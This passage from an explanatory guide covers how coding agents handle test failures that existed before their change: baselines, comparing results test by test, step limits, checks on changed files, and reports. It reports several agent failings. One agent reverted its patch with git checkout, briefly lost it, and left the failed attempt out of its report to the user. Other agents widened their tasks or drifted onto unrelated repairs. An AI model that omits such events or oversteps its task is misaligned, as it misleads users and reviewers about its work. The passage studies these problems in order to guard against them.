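2. Run the tests there. Save the command, the library versions, and each test's name, result and error message.
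3. Run the failing tests a few more times, and mark any that sometimes pass as flaky.
4. Fix the issue in the working copy.
5. Run the same command there with the same libraries.
6. Compare the results test by test, and re-run each apparent new failure in both copies.

| Before the change | After it | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails with the same error | The change probably didn't cause the failure, but the test may still concern the issue |
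| Fails | Fails with a different error | The change may have exposed or caused a second problem |
| Passes | Fails | This may be a regression, a flaky test or an outdated expectation |
| Fails | Passes | The change may have fixed it, or the test may be flaky |
| Has a result | Has none | The test didn't run, so the comparison is incomplete |

Comparing only the number of failing tests before and after a fix can miss a new failure. For example, nine tests might fail both before and after a date fix because a flaky timing test passed by luck the second time while the calendar export broke.

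*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a real case where only the totals matched. Hua runs an automated system whose agents work on six software projects. One agent's fix produced 9 failures, 10 errors and 2 skipped tests in a restricted sandbox. In a different sandbox, the same suite produced 7 failures, 12 errors and 4 skipped tests, the same counts as the baseline. A report at the time attributed the difference to the restricted sandbox.

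The records could not support that explanation. They held no results for individual tests, so the failures after the fix may not have been the same ones as before. They also didn't show where the baseline had run, or whether the code or libraries had changed between the two later runs. Hua now lists the cause as undetermined, and thinks even a proper match with the baseline shows only that a failure is not a new regression, not that the environment caused it.

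Hua's system can also check a patch on a machine outside the agent's sandbox. That machine issues a signed record that ties the test result to the starting commit, the exact code and the environment. In trials, the system rejected the record if any of these had changed. This should stop an agent from relying on a test result from an earlier version of its patch, but someone has to maintain the extra machine. Hua has no data on how many false passes this check prevents in real use.

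A baseline run can damage the agent's work if the agent does it too late. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had already written a patch for pytest when it decided to compare against a baseline. It backed up its changed files and restored the originals with `git checkout`, but the shell then stopped on an undefined variable before any test ran. The agent was left with no patch in its working copy and an empty baseline file, which a careless reader could take to mean that nothing had failed.

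The agent restored its patch from the backups and reran the baseline. It reported the eventual results but not the failed attempt, so the user would not have learned that the patch had briefly disappeared.

*ANTE* contains two similar accidents. One agent found that its edits were missing and suspected `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside. Another tried to discard an edit with `git checkout`, found that Git's record of the project's files was corrupt, and spent its last five steps repairing it.

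OpenAI's starter prompt forbids `git checkout --` and `git reset --hard` unless the user asks for them. The rule mainly protects the user's work, but it would also discourage agents from reverting their own patch to get a baseline test run. Running the baseline before the first edit is safer still. If an agent needs a baseline later, it can run the tests in a separate copy of the unpatched code, but it must check that they load the code from that copy. Some Python installations keep loading code from the folder the agent edited, so both runs would test the patched version.

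### A failure that an agent attributed correctly

The agent described earlier, which correctly attributed 13 old failures to the network, also comes from *ANTE*. The method trains a model to write three things before each action: a short summary of the information it has, a prediction of what will happen, and whether that prediction is reliable. Training rewards the model for marking correct predictions as reliable and penalises it for marking wrong ones as reliable.

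The task came from Requests, a Python library for sending requests to websites. Uploads crashed when the name of the request method was a particular kind of text string. The agent converted the name to the ordinary kind, then made four checks, each time marking its prediction as uncertain. The checks separated the network failures from the effects of its change. It then submitted the fix without trying to repair the network tests. The patch passed all six fail-to-pass tests and all 56 pass-to-pass tests.

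The task was the same for the agent that suspected `git stash`. That agent wrote summaries but no predictions, and one of its attempted fixes broke 43 tests. It had not resolved the issue after 50 steps.

The researchers picked this case to illustrate their method, so it can't show how often the trained model attributes failures correctly. The model resolved 57.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 percentage points more than a similar model trained without the predictions. That gain could have come from many things besides better handling of old failures.

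Nobody seems to have compared agents with and without a baseline run on the same tasks. The main drawback of a baseline is the time for at least one extra run of the test suite, which matters if the suite takes an hour. The Agyn agents had instructions to establish a baseline but still drifted from their issue.

### Limits on what the agent runs, tries and changes

Teams can also intervene at other points, from the moment the agent sees an unrelated failure to the moment it submits its patch.

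| Measure | When it interrupts the drift | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only relevant tests | Before the agent sees an unrelated failure | Misses damage elsewhere | Alonso and colleagues tested a version, with inconclusive results |
| Ask before widening the task | Before the agent starts a repair | Someone has to answer | Agents overstepped less in a harness that asks, but it differed in other ways |
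| Report the failure separately | Before the agent starts a repair | Maintainers have more reports to read | Recommended; Xu and colleagues tested what makes reports informative |
| Limit attempts | After the agent has started a repair | May abandon a failure that matters | Recommended, without a direct test |
| Check the changed files | Before the patch goes out | May reject a necessary edit | Hua used it in 48 runs, without a comparison group |

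Vaughan recommends naming the tests that matter for each part of the code and running the full suite only after changes to shared or core parts. Like Geng and Neubig's rule, this would keep the agent from seeing the plotting crashes but could miss the calendar export test. A reasonable compromise is to run the date tests after each edit, then run the full suite once at the end and compare its results with the baseline.

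A limit on attempts should cover all the existing failures together. An agent allowed three attempts at each of nine failing tests could still use up its whole run on them. A shared limit of 15 steps would be enough to read the error messages and trace a few causes.

The limits in current instructions are looser. OpenAI's starter prompt tells the agent to stop and summarise if it keeps editing the same files without clear progress. An agent moving from the plotting tests to the download tests would edit different files, so it might never meet that condition. The prompts in *ANTE* tell the agent to change its approach after something has failed twice. That prevents repetition, but the agent could still keep working on the plotting crashes by trying new approaches. The 50-step run on Requests also had this instruction.

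In an experiment with 12 kinds of task, Hua gave a few agents a stricter budget, allowing a second call to repair the work in only two kinds. The experiment also included a task where an installation timed out and no change to the product was justified. The agents handled it correctly in all four runs. This is one of the few direct tests of an environment failure, but four runs are far too few to estimate how often agents would get it wrong.

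After the experiment, Hua checked the final files from all 48 runs and found changes only in the two files that the task permitted. This check would have caught an agent that rewrote a plotting file, but not one that made an unneeded edit inside the date parser or wasted 40 steps on a repair it later undid. Strict checks can also reject harmless work. Three of Hua's runs broke a rule because the agents put new tests among the old ones instead of after them, even though the old tests were intact.

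Often nobody knows in advance which files a fix will need. In that case, the agent could give a reason for each changed file before it submits the patch, and a reviewer or a second model could reject changes to files whose reason doesn't concern the issue. This would be more flexible than a fixed list of allowed files, but it depends on the reviewer or model noticing a bad reason.

Asking first is harder in unattended work, and OpenAI's starter prompt tells agents not to end their turn with a question unless they are "truly blocked". An agent that finds the rounding bug at night can finish the date fix and ask about the bug in the pull request, since it doesn't need an immediate answer.

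An agent can record what it has learned in a separate report without acting on it, but the report has to contain more than the name of a test. Xu and colleagues wrote questions about what had happened while an agent worked on 37 tasks. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, while one that read only the agent's reports answered 52.0%. Much of the missing information concerned events that the reports mentioned in too little detail.

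Briefly mentioning an event in a report made no detectable difference to the score, but adding evidence from the record raised it by about 19 percentage points more than a mention did. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose the evidence, so ordinary reports would probably gain less. Even so, a report is likely to be more useful with the test names, the expected and actual amounts, and the command that reproduces the failure than with only "two rounding tests failed before my change."

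The agent should write one report per cause. The four plotting crashes need only one, and the download failures may need none if only the agent's sandbox lacks network access. The agent should search the existing issues before filing a report. Otherwise, ten agents working on ten bugs could each report the same failures.

### One instruction applied to three failures

The following instruction combines these measures in a form short enough for AGENTS.md:

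> Fix the reported issue. Change anything else only if you cannot fix or check the issue otherwise. Before editing, run the tests in a separate copy of the project and save each failing test's name and error. You may use up to 15 steps in total to find out why these tests fail, but do not repair them unless they concern the issue or block your work. After editing, compare each test's result with its earlier one, and re-run new failures in both copies. Do not finish while your change is breaking a test, unless the issue makes that test's expectation wrong. In that case, update the test and explain why. You may finish while tests that failed before your edit still fail. Report each cause once, with the error and your evidence. If you don't know the cause, write "cause unknown", not "unrelated".

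Nobody has tested this instruction as a whole. Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments give some support for telling agents they may finish, though this also made agents miss more real bugs. The 15-step limit is a guess for runs of about 100 steps, and teams should adjust it to their own tasks.

An agent fixing a date parser may see a billing test fail because of a rounding error. In two or three steps, it can trace the error to the billing code and see that this code never calls the date parser, so the failure is unrelated. It then leaves the billing code alone, finishes the date fix, and reports the bug with the expected and actual amounts and the command that reproduces it. A maintainer can turn the report into an issue and assign it to someone, possibly another agent.

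A broken import at the top of the parser's file, as in the earlier example, is a blocking failure because none of the date tests can start. If the project specifies an older version of the library, the agent should install that version in its sandbox and leave the repository unchanged. If the project is supposed to work with the newer version, the agent should include the repair in the pull request, with a sentence explaining why.

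The agent then has to extend its baseline, because the date tests had no results the first time and some of them may have old failures. It should make the same import repair, and nothing else, in a second clean copy and run the tests there. Otherwise, every old failure among the date tests would look like damage from the date fix.

**A failure of unknown cause.** The calendar export test fails in the baseline because one event is missing from the exported file. The agent fixes the parser for dates written like 03/04/2021, but the test still fails with the same error. The parser may still be the cause, since the missing event's date might be written as 03-04-2021, a format the fix doesn't cover. The agent should find the missing event and check its date. If the parser misreads that date because of the reported bug, the failure is part of the issue and the agent should extend its fix.

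If the agent uses up its 15 steps without finding the event, it may submit the fix for 03/04/2021. It should report that the cause is unknown and that the export code calls the parser, and list the date formats it did not check. The limit would not apply if the export test had passed in the baseline and kept failing only in the working copy. The agent would then have to find the cause, undo the change that broke the test, or report that the issue is not finished.
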